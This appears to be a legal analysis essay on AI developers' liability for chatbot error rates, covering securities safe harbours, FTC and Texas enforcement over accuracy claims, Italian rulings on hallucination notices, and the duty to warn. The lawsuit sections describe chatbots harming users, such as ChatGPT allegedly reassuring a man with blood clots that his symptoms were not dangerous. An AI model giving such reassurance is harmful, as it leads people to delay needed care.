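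Precise forecasts are fairly safe. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) describes an earlier case in which the safe harbour covered Tesla's goal of making 5,000 cars a week. A developer could similarly forecast that it will halve its error rate next year. The safe harbour would not cover a statement of its present error rate, because that isn't a forecast.

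The main issue in the D.C. Circuit's *In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2015) was what counts as a "meaningful" warning. Harman made audio equipment and portable satellite navigation devices. In April 2007 it confirmed a forecast that it would sell 618,000 of the navigation devices in the financial year, and its chief executive said "that plan is proceeding". It had sold 300,000 in the first nine months, including only 84,000 in the latest quarter, so it needed to sell 318,000 in the final quarter. According to the investors, it also had a large stock of obsolete devices that it could sell only at a loss, if at all.

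Harman had opened the call by saying that forward-looking statements were subject to "risks and uncertainties" and referring listeners to its official reports. The trial judge thought this was enough, but the appeal court disagreed and let the case continue. Simpson Thacher's *Circuit Court Decisions Addressing the PSLRA's Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (2015) reports that the judges found the warnings were not specific to the company, did not address the particular forecasts, and were inconsistent with what had already happened. The D&O Diary's *Court of Appeals Warns Against Complacency in the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* (2015) quotes the judges' comparison with a hiker who warns his companion about a possible ditch when he is nearly certain that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

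By this standard, "AI can make mistakes" would not protect a developer that forecast fewer errors while its own tests showed them increasing. The warning would have to mention the tests. Other courts may be more lenient. Harman International Industries (2016) told the Supreme Court that most federal appeals courts consider only the wording of a warning, not what the company knew. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the disagreement among the courts remains.

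### Whether buyers ignore vague praise

Defenders of the puffery rule argue that it is harmless because everyone knows that sellers exaggerate and ignores phrases like "highly reliable". The Harman case slightly supports this. The company's annual report described sales of its navigation devices as "very strong", and after its release the share price rose from $112.93 to $113.39, or 0.4%. The report contained much other information, so even that small rise may have had other causes.

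The trial judge called the phrase "very strong" puffery, but the D.C. Circuit held that investors could plausibly take it as a specific statement about recent sales, given the unsold stock and missed targets that the company had allegedly left out. Vague praise is therefore not completely safe when the seller knows facts that contradict it.

Some professional buyers seem to rely on vague assurances. LLRX quotes a lawyer who had been afraid to use AI until the makers of a tool called Eve assured him that it had safeguards to "minimize hallucinations". He then used it to help draft his court documents, although that phrase could mean almost anything and lawyers should be better than most people at noticing empty promises. He gave this account while explaining himself to a court, so he had an obvious reason to blame the seller.

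The puffery rule could do harm even if buyers ignored all vague praise, because a seller that published a low error rate would take on a warranty risk that a rival making only vague claims avoids. Abolishing the rule would not solve this, since a company that could be sued for saying "highly reliable" would probably just stop saying it.

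## Consumer protection enforcement

A customer who sues over a false claim usually has to show that it caused a loss, but a consumer protection agency usually doesn't. The agency can act before any customer complains, and it can object to a claim just because the company had no evidence for it at the time. A developer that advertises "97% accurate" therefore has to consider regulators as well as customers who might sue.

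### What counts as deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices, and every state has a similar law. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three elements of deception. The company's conduct must mislead consumers or be likely to mislead them, their interpretation must be reasonable in the circumstances, and the misleading point must be material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

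Regulators judge an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message a reasonable reader takes from it. An advertisement can therefore be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. There is rarely any doubt that an error rate is material, since it affects whether people buy a tool and how carefully they check its output.

The FTC also requires companies to substantiate their claims. In a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, it held that a company acts unlawfully if it makes a factual claim about a product without a reasonable basis. A developer that advertises 97% accuracy without testing therefore breaks the rule even if a later test confirms the figure. The amount of evidence required depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of the evidence and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that writes "tests show" must also have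 the tests it refers to.

A developer that states a reliability percentage implies that it has measured reliability, so it needs records of how many outputs it checked, how it chose them, who graded them and whether they resembled customers' work. A general phrase needs much less support. "Highly reliable" is usually puffery, and nobody disputes that a chatbot can make mistakes.

The more extreme an accuracy claim is, the more outputs a developer must check to support it. If a developer grades 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and finds 20 errors, it can claim 98% accuracy to within about one percentage point, at the 95% confidence level. To claim an error rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, it would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

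### Pieces Technologies and the 1-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' care and draft progress notes. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. The company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, though the two limits are equal.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced what he called a first-of-its-kind settlement with Pieces. His office alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The office offered no competing figure, and it did not answer when Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, asked how it had investigated. Pieces said it had given the state an interview and extensive documents, including its calculations.

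The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations in clinical summaries and that it had spent several years building its own. Its system selects summaries at random, and a second AI compares them with the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects any errors.

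Pieces had an understandable reason to screen the summaries with an AI, since physicians would need 25,000 hours to read 300,000 of them at five minutes each. Physicians in this system see only what the AI flags, so the published rate leaves out every error the AI misses. If it misses half of the severe hallucinations, the true rate is twice the measured one. The rate also depends on which errors Pieces counts as severe. Pieces may have given hospitals the wrong idea of what its figure measured, even if it calculated the figure honestly.

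The settlement requires Pieces to disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy metrics it uses in its marketing. Pieces must also tell current and future customers about any known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products, inform its directors and employees about the order, and accept monitoring. The terms last five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end them after one. Pieces paid nothing, although Texas law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

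Texas let Pieces keep publishing numbers but required it to explain them. The result is close to an informative disclosure. However, the duty to explain a metric applies only if Pieces advertises one, so the company could also comply by dropping the figure. Dropping it would not remove the duty to disclose harmful uses.

Pieces may have stopped advertising an accuracy rate. Smarter Technologies announced in September 2025 that it had acquired Pieces and launched a product based on its software (SmarterDx, 2025). The product description that AI Incident Database reproduces mentions "improving accuracy" but gives no rate. This is weak evidence that the settlement led the company to stop disclosing one, because Pieces may still give hospitals a figure privately, and new owners often rewrite marketing for other reasons.

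### Workado's 98% and DoNotPay's robot lawyer

The FTC had a stronger case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, the model was trained to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing content. The model was right about 53% of the time on non-academic text.

Even the FTC described its 53% figure in two ways. Its announcement gives 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, while *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's formal analysis of the settlement, gives it as the accuracy on non-academic text written by AI. The second description leaves out how often the detector wrongly labelled human writing as AI-written. A user would need to know that before comparing the detector with a coin toss, because a detector that labelled everything as AI-written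 would score 100% on AI-written text.

The FTC alleged that Workado's claim of 98% accuracy for its detector was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence when it made the claim. The allegation about evidence matters most to an honest developer, because the FTC could have won on it without measuring the detector's accuracy.

Under the settlement, Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and the company already has reliable evidence for them. The evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", which would be a problem for a developer that changed its model and kept advertising the old result. Workado must keep the evidence and, within a day of making a claim, describe that evidence on any web page about the product. The order imposes no fine, but it lasts 20 years, and each later violation can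 bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

The FTC commissioners approved the final order against Workado 3-0. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues* dates the approval to 28 August 2025. Workado did not admit wrongdoing, but it had to send customers a letter the FTC had drafted. CyberScoop quotes Workado's promise not to make accuracy claims "unless we can prove them".

As in Texas, the company may still publish a number if it explains the evidence. The order is stricter about vague claims than the puffery rule because it covers any statement about how well the product works. Workado probably couldn't replace "98% accurate" with "highly effective" without some evidence for that too. But it could say nothing about accuracy, or warn that the detector can make mistakes.

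The FTC has also acted against performance claims that contained no number. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer", a phrase that implies a comparison with a human lawyer. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed any lawyers to check. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify past subscribers, and not to claim without evidence that its service could replace a professional. Pieces and Workado paid nothing, so leaving out the percentage is not a reliable way to avoid FTC action.

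The FTC has since become more permissive toward AI in one respect. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, which sells AI writing software, citing the Trump administration's plan to promote AI. That order addressed the risk that customers might use the software to write fake reviews. It did not concern false claims about how well the software worked. The FTC entered 2026 less willing to restrict AI tools for what users might do with them, but the Workado order and the substantiation rule remained in force. The director's comment on Workado suggests a reason to keep enforcing the rule, since he argued that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate AI companies to reach customers.

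Gillis and colleagues expect state enforcement to become more important as federal enforcement shrinks. State consumer laws are often broader than the federal one, and nearly all of them also let consumers sue. A developer that advertises an error rate nationally might therefore have to defend it to dozens of attorneys general, although a measured, clearly described rate would be hard for any of them to challenge.

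### When a disclaimer fails to correct an impression

Under FTC guidance, routine disclaimers may not cure an otherwise deceptive message, so developers who argue that a general warning corrects the impression their advertising creates might not succeed. In 2022, a federal court applied this principle to FleetCor, a fuel card company that had advertised savings on each gallon and relied on fine print to limit the offer. Gillis and colleagues quote the court's conclusion that "the tiny, inscrutable print of the disclaimers does not cure the net impression".

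They suggest that courts could reason similarly about chatbots. They find it unclear whether a notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protects the company, and think a disclaimer is least likely to help when a company offers a chatbot specifically to give advice, such as on tax or health. Consumer finance companies face a further risk because federal law also prohibits them from taking unreasonable advantage of customers' reliance. A mortgage company whose chatbot misstates repayment terms could break that rule even if it displayed a warning.

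This is an argument by analogy, and FleetCor differs from a typical chatbot case. Its disclaimers were hard to read and limited a specific promise about money. The notice beneath a chat box is usually legible and does not contradict an advertisement that only calls the chatbot helpful. Someone who sees both will conclude that the product is useful but sometimes wrong, which is roughly true. The warning becomes much less convincing if the company tells people to file their taxes with the chatbot.

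A legible disclaimer can still fail if it does not correct the false part of the message. Suppose Workado had printed "Results may vary" in large type below its 98% claim. Customers would still have expected accuracy near 98% on marketing copy. "We measured 98% on academic essays and have not tested other writing" would have corrected that impression, assuming Workado had measured this. Under the net impression test, the more specific disclaimer is safer, at least for a company that has already advertised a number.

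### DeepSeek's notice in Italy

Regulators have also acted against warnings that were too weak. In April 2025 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for failing to tell users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. The only notice in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", in English, even when the user wrote in Italian.

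The AGCM called DeepSeek's warning excessively generic in its opening notice, which AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, quotes in *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025). DeepSeek's terms of use were more explicit about errors and told users not to treat the output as medical, legal or financial advice. But like the warning, the terms were in English, and users could reach them only by scrolling to the bottom of the homepage and clicking a link. The AGCM did not think they made up for the weak warning.

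The AGCM's reasoning on materiality is unusual because DeepSeek's service was free. The AGCM treated choosing one chatbot over a competitor's as a commercial decision, and argued that people would make it in the mistaken belief that they could fully trust the answers. The same belief might then affect their decisions about health or money. This reasoning could justify requiring developers to disclose error rates, since someone choosing between two fallible chatbots would want to know which makes fewer mistakes.

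DeepSeek replied that no developer has found a way to eliminate hallucinations, that it was working to reduce them, and that its notices were already sufficient. It still offered commitments, and AGCM (2025) made them binding on 16 December 2025 without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. The main changes to its notices are listed below, translated from Italian where necessary.

| | Before | After |
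|---|---|---|
| Below the chat box | "AI-generated, for reference only", in English | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies", in Italian |
| In answers on medicine, law or finance | "This response is AI generated, for reference only", in English | "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy", in Italian |
| Sign-up page | No warning about errors | Almost the same warning as below the chat box |
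| Terms of use | In English, with a link at the foot of the homepage | In Italian, with links from the chat box notice and the sign-up page |
| Error rate | None | None |

The AGCM preferred the new text because it found the instruction to check answers clearer and thought the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies made the text more effective. It also valued the language, the design of the notice and the link to the terms. If DeepSeek breaks the commitments, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated breaches it can suspend the business for up to 30 days.

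The new wording is slightly more informative and much more visible. It says that answers can be wrong, which "For reference only" does not. Italians who read no English previously had no warning they could understand. But the new notice gives users no way to estimate the chance of error. The notice on medical, legal and financial answers is even less specific than the one below the chat box, because it doesn't mention inaccuracies. A user may infer from its appearance that the topic is sensitive, but can't tell whether DeepSeek is worse at law than at history.

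DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations. In its *Formulario impegni* (2025), the company describes filtering its training data, training the model on specially written questions and answers, and using a reward model that penalises hallucinations. It says the reward model significantly reduces the hallucination rate. DeepSeek could know this only by measuring the rate, but the commitments include neither a starting figure nor a target, so it will be hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept its promise.

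The AGCM then accepted even more familiar wording from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral had argued that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, much as the clinic in the Hamm case argued that consumers check chatbots' answers. Mistral also had a help page about hallucinations. Under its commitments, Mistral's chatbot Le Chat displays a permanent notice in Italian meaning "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers." AGCM (2026) described this as effective information, citing the clear instruction and the explicit mention of errors. A third case, against the chatbot service NOVA AI, ended similarly, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

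The law firm network GALA notes in *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the DeepSeek decision does not directly bind other developers. AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, has also reserved the right to take action itself because it considers DeepSeek a kind of search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AGCM disagreed with that classification. As part of its evidence, it asked both Google and DeepSeek how they were. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek answered that it was well.

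### What companies are likely to learn

A developer could conclude from the Pieces and Workado cases that it should never publish an error rate. Regulators investigated both companies over specific figures that no rule required them to publish. Numbers are also easier for regulators to challenge than vague claims. The FTC could compare Workado's 98% with a test result, but it would have had no such simple check for an equally poor detector advertised only as "trusted by writers". Announcing a case can also hurt a company. Pieces paid no penalty and admitted nothing, but its customers still read that the state had accused it of making false claims.

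The orders support publishing defensible figures rather than using vague descriptions. Neither order bans numbers, but both require the company to explain any it uses. In both cases, the claim went beyond the evidence. Workado's figure did not apply to the writing its customers submitted, and Pieces claimed an error rate so low that it would be difficult to verify. Neither case involved a company that had tested its product on the advertised task, described the test and reported an ordinary error rate.

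That kind of disclosure is also fairly easy to support. If a developer finds that its chatbot answers 9% of 4,000 factual questions wrongly, the sample supports the figure to within about one percentage point. The FTC would have little reason to object if the developer named the test and did not present the result as the error rate for another task, such as tax advice. Disclosing a 9% error rate is also safer than claiming a very low one, because an advertiser gets into trouble for overstating its product's quality. A developer unsure of its result could round the error rate up.

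The case for avoiding numbers is therefore strongest for companies that haven't tested their products or want to advertise extremely low error rates, and fairly weak for a large developer with good test results and ordinary error rates. Even that developer faces some uncertainty. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing, though they will probably require information about a model's testing and training. A cautious lawyer might prefer to wait until those standards are clearer.

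The Italian cases give developers more reason to wait before publishing an error rate. The AGCM has approved particular sentences that developers can easily copy, and none contains an error rate. Neither Texas nor the FTC has approved a particular test in the same way, so a developer that publishes a rate must still decide how much evidence is enough to support it.

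## The duty to warn

A company can avoid claims that it misdescribed its product by saying nothing about it, but people the product injures can still sue the company for failing to warn them. US courts have sometimes objected that warnings were too generic, as the Italian regulator did with DeepSeek's. But the duty to warn also gives companies a reason to add so many warnings that readers stop noticing them. Courts also haven't settled whether the duty applies to a chatbot's answers.

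### What an adequate warning contains

Analysis of the duty to warn usually starts with section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. The Restatement summarises the law, and state courts can choose whether to follow it. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving the warning out made the product "not reasonably safe". Under the official commentary, courts should consider a warning's content, clarity and intensity, and the people likely to use the product. In practice, courts mostly ask whether the warning identifies the danger, conveys how serious it is, explains how to avoid it, and appears where users will see it.

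MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical (1985), an earlier case, shows how specific a warning may have to be. Carole MacDonald had a stroke after taking a birth control pill for almost three years. The manufacturer's booklet warned of blood clots, including in the brain, and estimated that each year about one user in 2,000 had a clotting disorder serious enough to need hospital treatment, but it did not use the word "stroke". A jury found for MacDonald, and the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the verdict. The booklet gave better figures than any chatbot's notice, but the jury could still find it inadequate because it did not name the injury in a word that patients would recognise.

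By that standard, "can make mistakes" is a poor warning because it doesn't name an injury or suggest that one is possible. It may also be legally redundant, since makers generally have no duty to warn of dangers that are obvious or widely known. Kelley and colleagues found that most people already know AI can make mistakes. But few probably know which medical questions a chatbot gets wrong, and the duty covers that kind of danger.

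### Why warnings multiply

Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products (1988) is the standard case on the drawbacks of adding warnings. Cotton looked after propane heaters on a building site, and gas escaping from used cylinders caught fire and burned him badly. The cylinders carried a label describing the gas as flammable. He argued that Buckeye should also have warned that a cylinder can leak when it seems empty, and told workers to close the valves.

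The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Buckeye. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that each item added to a warning takes users' time and attention and makes the other items less noticeable, although after an accident, a warning about that particular accident always seems to have almost no downside. Suppose, for illustration, that people read five lines of any list of dangers. With a five-line list, everyone reads the line that matters to them, but if the list has 50 lines and people read five at random, only one in ten does.

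Another appeals court took a similar view in Robinson v. McNeil (2010). Karen Robinson took Children's Motrin, a brand of ibuprofen, and developed a rare and severe skin disease. The label warned of severe allergic reactions but did not name the disease. She lost, partly because a jury found that she had been careless herself. Judge Richard Posner also thought that labels covering every rare reaction in detail would overload consumers and become useless.

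These two decisions protect makers from some demands for more warnings, but a company can't rely on getting a judge like Williams or Posner. In *Doctrinal Collapse in Products Liability* (1990), the law professors James Henderson and Aaron Twerski argued that courts rarely give proper weight to the drawbacks of a warning. The injured person has to propose only one more sentence, and jurors compare the near-zero cost of printing it with a serious injury. They don't see the hundreds of other sentences that other injured people could propose with equal justification. Henderson and Twerski later drafted the Restatement, whose commentary includes a caution that too much detail can distract users from the important parts of a warning.

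A maker can therefore lose a lawsuit over a missing warning but hardly ever over an unnecessary one, so it adds warnings. This explains AI developers' help pages and terms of service fairly well, but not the notice beside the chat box, which has become shorter over the years. If developers were mainly worried about the duty to warn, that notice should be longer, more like the label on a medicine bottle.

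In Cotton, the court accepted Buckeye's use of a brief message on the cylinder and a more detailed pamphlet, which it gave to Cotton's employer. Developers could argue that they do the same when a chatbot has a short notice on the screen and longer pages elsewhere. But the word "flammable" on the cylinder named a specific hazard, whereas "can make mistakes" is as vague as a label saying that propane can cause problems.

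Unlike a gas cylinder manufacturer, a chatbot developer can also limit each warning to users who ask about the relevant subject. Someone asking about a rash doesn't need to see a warning about tax. This greatly reduces the problem that worried Williams and weakens the argument that a developer has to be vague to be brief.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is a product

Section 2(c) applies only to products, and American courts have usually not treated information as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had distributed the book in the United States but had not written or edited it.

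The Ninth Circuit held that strict product liability covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. It distinguished earlier decisions about aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. The court added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

The mushroom pickers also argued that Putnam should have warned readers either that the book was incomplete and they should not fully rely on it, or that Putnam had not checked it. The court required neither of these general warnings. Putnam could not have known whether the book needed a warning about completeness without investigating the text, which it had no duty to do. The judges thought a notice that Putnam had not checked the book was unnecessary, because publishers do not guarantee accuracy.

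An AI developer is in a weaker position than Putnam because it builds the system and usually tests it, so it can hardly claim general ignorance of the contents. But a chatbot's answer about a mushroom looks much like a page of the encyclopedia, and a court that follows the 1991 decision closely could treat it the same way.

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that software is not a tangible good and so falls outside strict product liability. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, rejected the company's motion to dismiss. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* reports that she treated the app as a product where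 the alleged defect comes from its design, but not where it comes from ideas or expressions within the app.

The defendants also argued that the US Constitution protects chatbot output as free speech. Conway replied that they had not explained why words from a language model are speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*).

Lawyers disagree about how much Garcia decided. According to the National Law Review, Judge Conway determined that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats that question as open, because Conway was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, and the parties settled before she reached their merits. The more cautious reading seems better. Character.AI displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, which is about as broad as a general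 warning can be. Because of the settlement, no jury considered whether that warning was adequate.

The rulings of 2026 have been mostly about procedure. In February, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together several lawsuits against OpenAI, but despite its title the order does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in those proceedings, according to the National Law Review. Google made a similar argument in May, when it asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's lawsuit over his son's suicide. It argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The EU has avoided this argument by explicitly covering software in its new Product Liability Directive.

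Conway's distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to claims about reliability. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to stay online for hours has a design problem, while a chatbot that gives the wrong drug dose has made a false statement, which seems to be content rather than design. But if a system gets one in five dosing questions wrong, that error rate is a property of the system, much like the failure rate of a brake. Injured users therefore have a better chance of bringing a product claim if they can show a pattern of errors, and a developer's own test results may be the best evidence of one.

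Even if chatbots are not products, injured users can sue for ordinary negligence, and many bring both negligence and strict product liability claims. The two differ less in practice than they seem to, because in California a maker's strict liability for failing to warn covers only dangers that it knew about or that science could have revealed at the time.

### The pastor's lawsuit over ChatGPT's health answers

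Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026) gives his account, which OpenAI has yet to answer at trial. In October 2024 he asked ChatGPT why his thigh sometimes went numb, and the answer included advice to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked about a prostate test, and ChatGPT interpreted it without giving that advice. His lawyers have charted these reminders against his use of ChatGPT and argue that the reminders disappeared as he came to trust it.

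In June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home and then a worse one while preaching. An emergency crew thought he was stable. ChatGPT's replies attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and supported his staying in a recliner. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, ChatGPT's reply described it as "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July, he nearly died of blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors attributed to immobility.

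Two of his claims are for failure to warn, one in strict liability and one in negligence. His lawyers call the notice he saw ("ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info.") a "small, meager label". They argue that a careful company would have clearly restricted the use of ChatGPT for medical advice, prominently disclosed that its medical advice is inaccurate and risky to follow, and explicitly warned people not to substitute ChatGPT for a professional.

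They do not ask for an error rate or any other number. All of their proposals could fit into two sentences, and OpenAI could take most of the wording from its own documents. It already instructs users in its terms of use not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. The dispute is therefore largely about how prominent the warning should be, and whether a warning in the terms counts if the chatbot's answers contradict it.

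California's Supreme Court considered a similar contradiction in Stevens v. Parke, Davis (1973), a case about an antibiotic with a rare but fatal side effect, and held that a drug company's vigorous promotion can cancel out an adequate printed warning. OpenAI's problem may be worse, because the reassurance came from the product itself and concerned the user's own symptoms. The company also promotes ChatGPT for health questions and launched a dedicated version, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

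Causation may be the harder part of the case for Winters, who has to show that a better warning would have changed what he did. He told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. OpenAI can argue that if he ignored them, he would have ignored an on-screen warning too. His lawyers answer that an early warning would have made him sceptical before he became dependent on ChatGPT, which is plausible but difficult to prove. Some states presume that people follow adequate warnings, but California courts have generally declined to.

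The case also shows how warnings multiply. His lawyers say OpenAI should have warned about bad medical advice, psychological dependency, harmful content, the limits of its safety features and special dangers to vulnerable people. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes another failure-to-warn claim, about drug doses. Each request is reasonable on its own, but a developer that put all these warnings beside the chat box would have the 50-line list.

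### Two warnings for a health question

Suppose a user describes a symptom to a chatbot and asks whether seeing a doctor can wait. The developer could show its usual notice or a more specific warning: "This chatbot often underestimates how urgent symptoms are. Do not use it to decide whether to see a doctor, because delay can be fatal."

| Part of the test | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|
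| Danger | Mistakes of any kind | Underestimating urgency |
| Seriousness | Not mentioned | Delay can be fatal |
| How to avoid it | Check important information | Ask a doctor instead |
| Prominence | Always visible, in small print | Appears with answers about symptoms |

The specific warning is clearly better on all four. The advice to check is of little use to someone with a symptom, who can't look it up the way a student can look up a date. According to his lawyers, Winters did check in a sense, by repeatedly asking ChatGPT whether it was certain that he did not need professional help.

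The specific warning needs evidence, particularly for the word "often". Winters's lawyers cite a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health in *Nature Medicine*, which used 60 cases written by clinicians and varied each one in 16 ways. The system missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. That would justify "often" for this product, though 960 answers about 60 cases are weaker evidence than answers about 960 separate cases, and Winters was using an older model.

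The wording also matters, because a list of specific dangers can imply that anything missing from it is safe. If the warning had listed symptoms such as chest pain and breathlessness, Winters could have read it as confirmation that he was safe, since he was mainly dizzy until the last morning. Anyone injured by an unlisted danger can argue that the list misled them in this way. A warning that names a kind of question, as this one does, is less open to that argument, but a user harmed by a wrong dose could still say that the developer had warned only about urgency.

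Whether the specific warning is legally safer depends mainly on how likely courts are to apply the duty to chatbots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 users a year each lose $500,000 after following bad health answers. If the duty applies, courts find the general warning inadequate 60% of the time, and 30% of claimants can prove that a better warning would have changed their behaviour. Claims then cost the developer 100 × $500,000 × 0.6 × 0.3, or $9 million a year. The specific warning prevents 20 of the losses, and courts find it inadequate only 10% of the time, so claims cost 80 × $500,000 × 0.1 × 0.3, or $1.2 million a year.

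The specific warning therefore saves $7.8 million if the duty applies and nothing if it doesn't. If testing and lost business cost $2 million a year, the developer should prefer the specific warning when the chance that the duty applies is above about 26%. After Garcia, that chance is probably higher for physical injuries, although a court that treated a chatbot's answers like the mushroom book would reject the claim whichever warning the developer had used.

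This calculation assumes that users read the warning, and it leaves out design claims. Under the Restatement, a maker that can reasonably remove a danger must do so rather than just warn about it. A developer that announces that its chatbot often underestimates urgency gives plaintiffs a reason to ask why it lets the chatbot answer such questions at all. Winters's lawyers already argue that OpenAI could have ended his conversations automatically, since ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics. A specific warning would help OpenAI against his failure-to-warn claims but hurt it on this design claim, because OpenAI would be admitting much more than it does with the general warning.

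A developer can avoid most of this conflict by changing the product and warning about the errors that remain. For example, it could make the chatbot direct people with possible emergencies to a doctor. The specific warning is then the safer choice if the duty applies. If the developer can't or won't fix the problem, the general warning may be safer, particularly if its lawyers expect courts to treat the chatbot's answers as information.

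The duty to warn also matters much less outside medicine. Product liability mostly covers injuries to people and damage to other property, so someone who loses money because a chatbot misread a lease or a tax rule usually has to rely on contract, misrepresentation or consumer law. If a developer knows its chatbot is bad at both drug doses and tax deductions, this doctrine gives it a reason to warn specifically about the doses but hardly any reason to warn specifically about the deductions.

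## How measuring errors can create evidence against a developer

A developer can't honestly warn that its chatbot "often" gets drug doses wrong until it has measured how often that happens. Measuring the error rate creates a record that an injured user's lawyers may be able to obtain, even if the developer never publishes the result. The developer may therefore have a legal reason to avoid both measuring the error rate and disclosing it.

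### From the test to the trial

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its chatbot in January with 500 questions about drug doses, and the chatbot gets 100 wrong. An engineer reports the 20% error rate and proposes a fix, but her manager postpones it. In June a user takes a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice, becomes ill and sues.

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The user's lawyers would ask for any tests on drug doses and the emails about them. Sending the report to the developer's lawyers would not keep the result secret, because attorney-client privilege protects requests for legal advice but not the facts behind them. If the developer deleted the report to keep it from the user, the judge could tell jurors to assume it was unfavourable. European courts generally allow much less discovery. But under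 the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, they can order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

The report shows that the developer had notice of the danger five months before the injury, which matters for the duty to warn. It also helps prove negligence. Under a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Say the chatbot answers 100,000 dose questions a year, and one wrong answer in 1,000 causes an injury costing $100,000. A 20% error rate then means 20 injuries and $2 million of harm a year, so the developer should have paid for a $1 million fix. If the test had found a 2% error rate, the expected harm would be $200,000, and the same report would help the developer show that postponing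 the fix was reasonable.

Punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the claimant, require worse conduct than compensatory damages do. In California, the claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice can include consciously disregarding people's safety. A company owes punitive damages only if a senior decision-maker was involved. So the manager's seniority and her reason for postponing the fix could matter more than the error rate.

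### General and specific knowledge

A developer's knowledge that its system sometimes errs proves little about fault, as Walters found when he sued OpenAI, but knowledge of a particular falsehood, which Starbuck says Google had, could prove much more. As evidence, an error rate for one task falls between the two. A rate of 20% would be poor evidence of actual malice, but in a negligence case the injured user only has to show that the developer should have foreseen this kind of harm, and a 20% rate is easily enough to show that.

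A recurring error is more damaging to the developer. If its records show that the chatbot, when asked for a child's dose of a particular medicine, gives the adult dose nine times out of ten, the developer knows almost exactly what error to expect. It could probably also prevent that error cheaply, for example with a filter.

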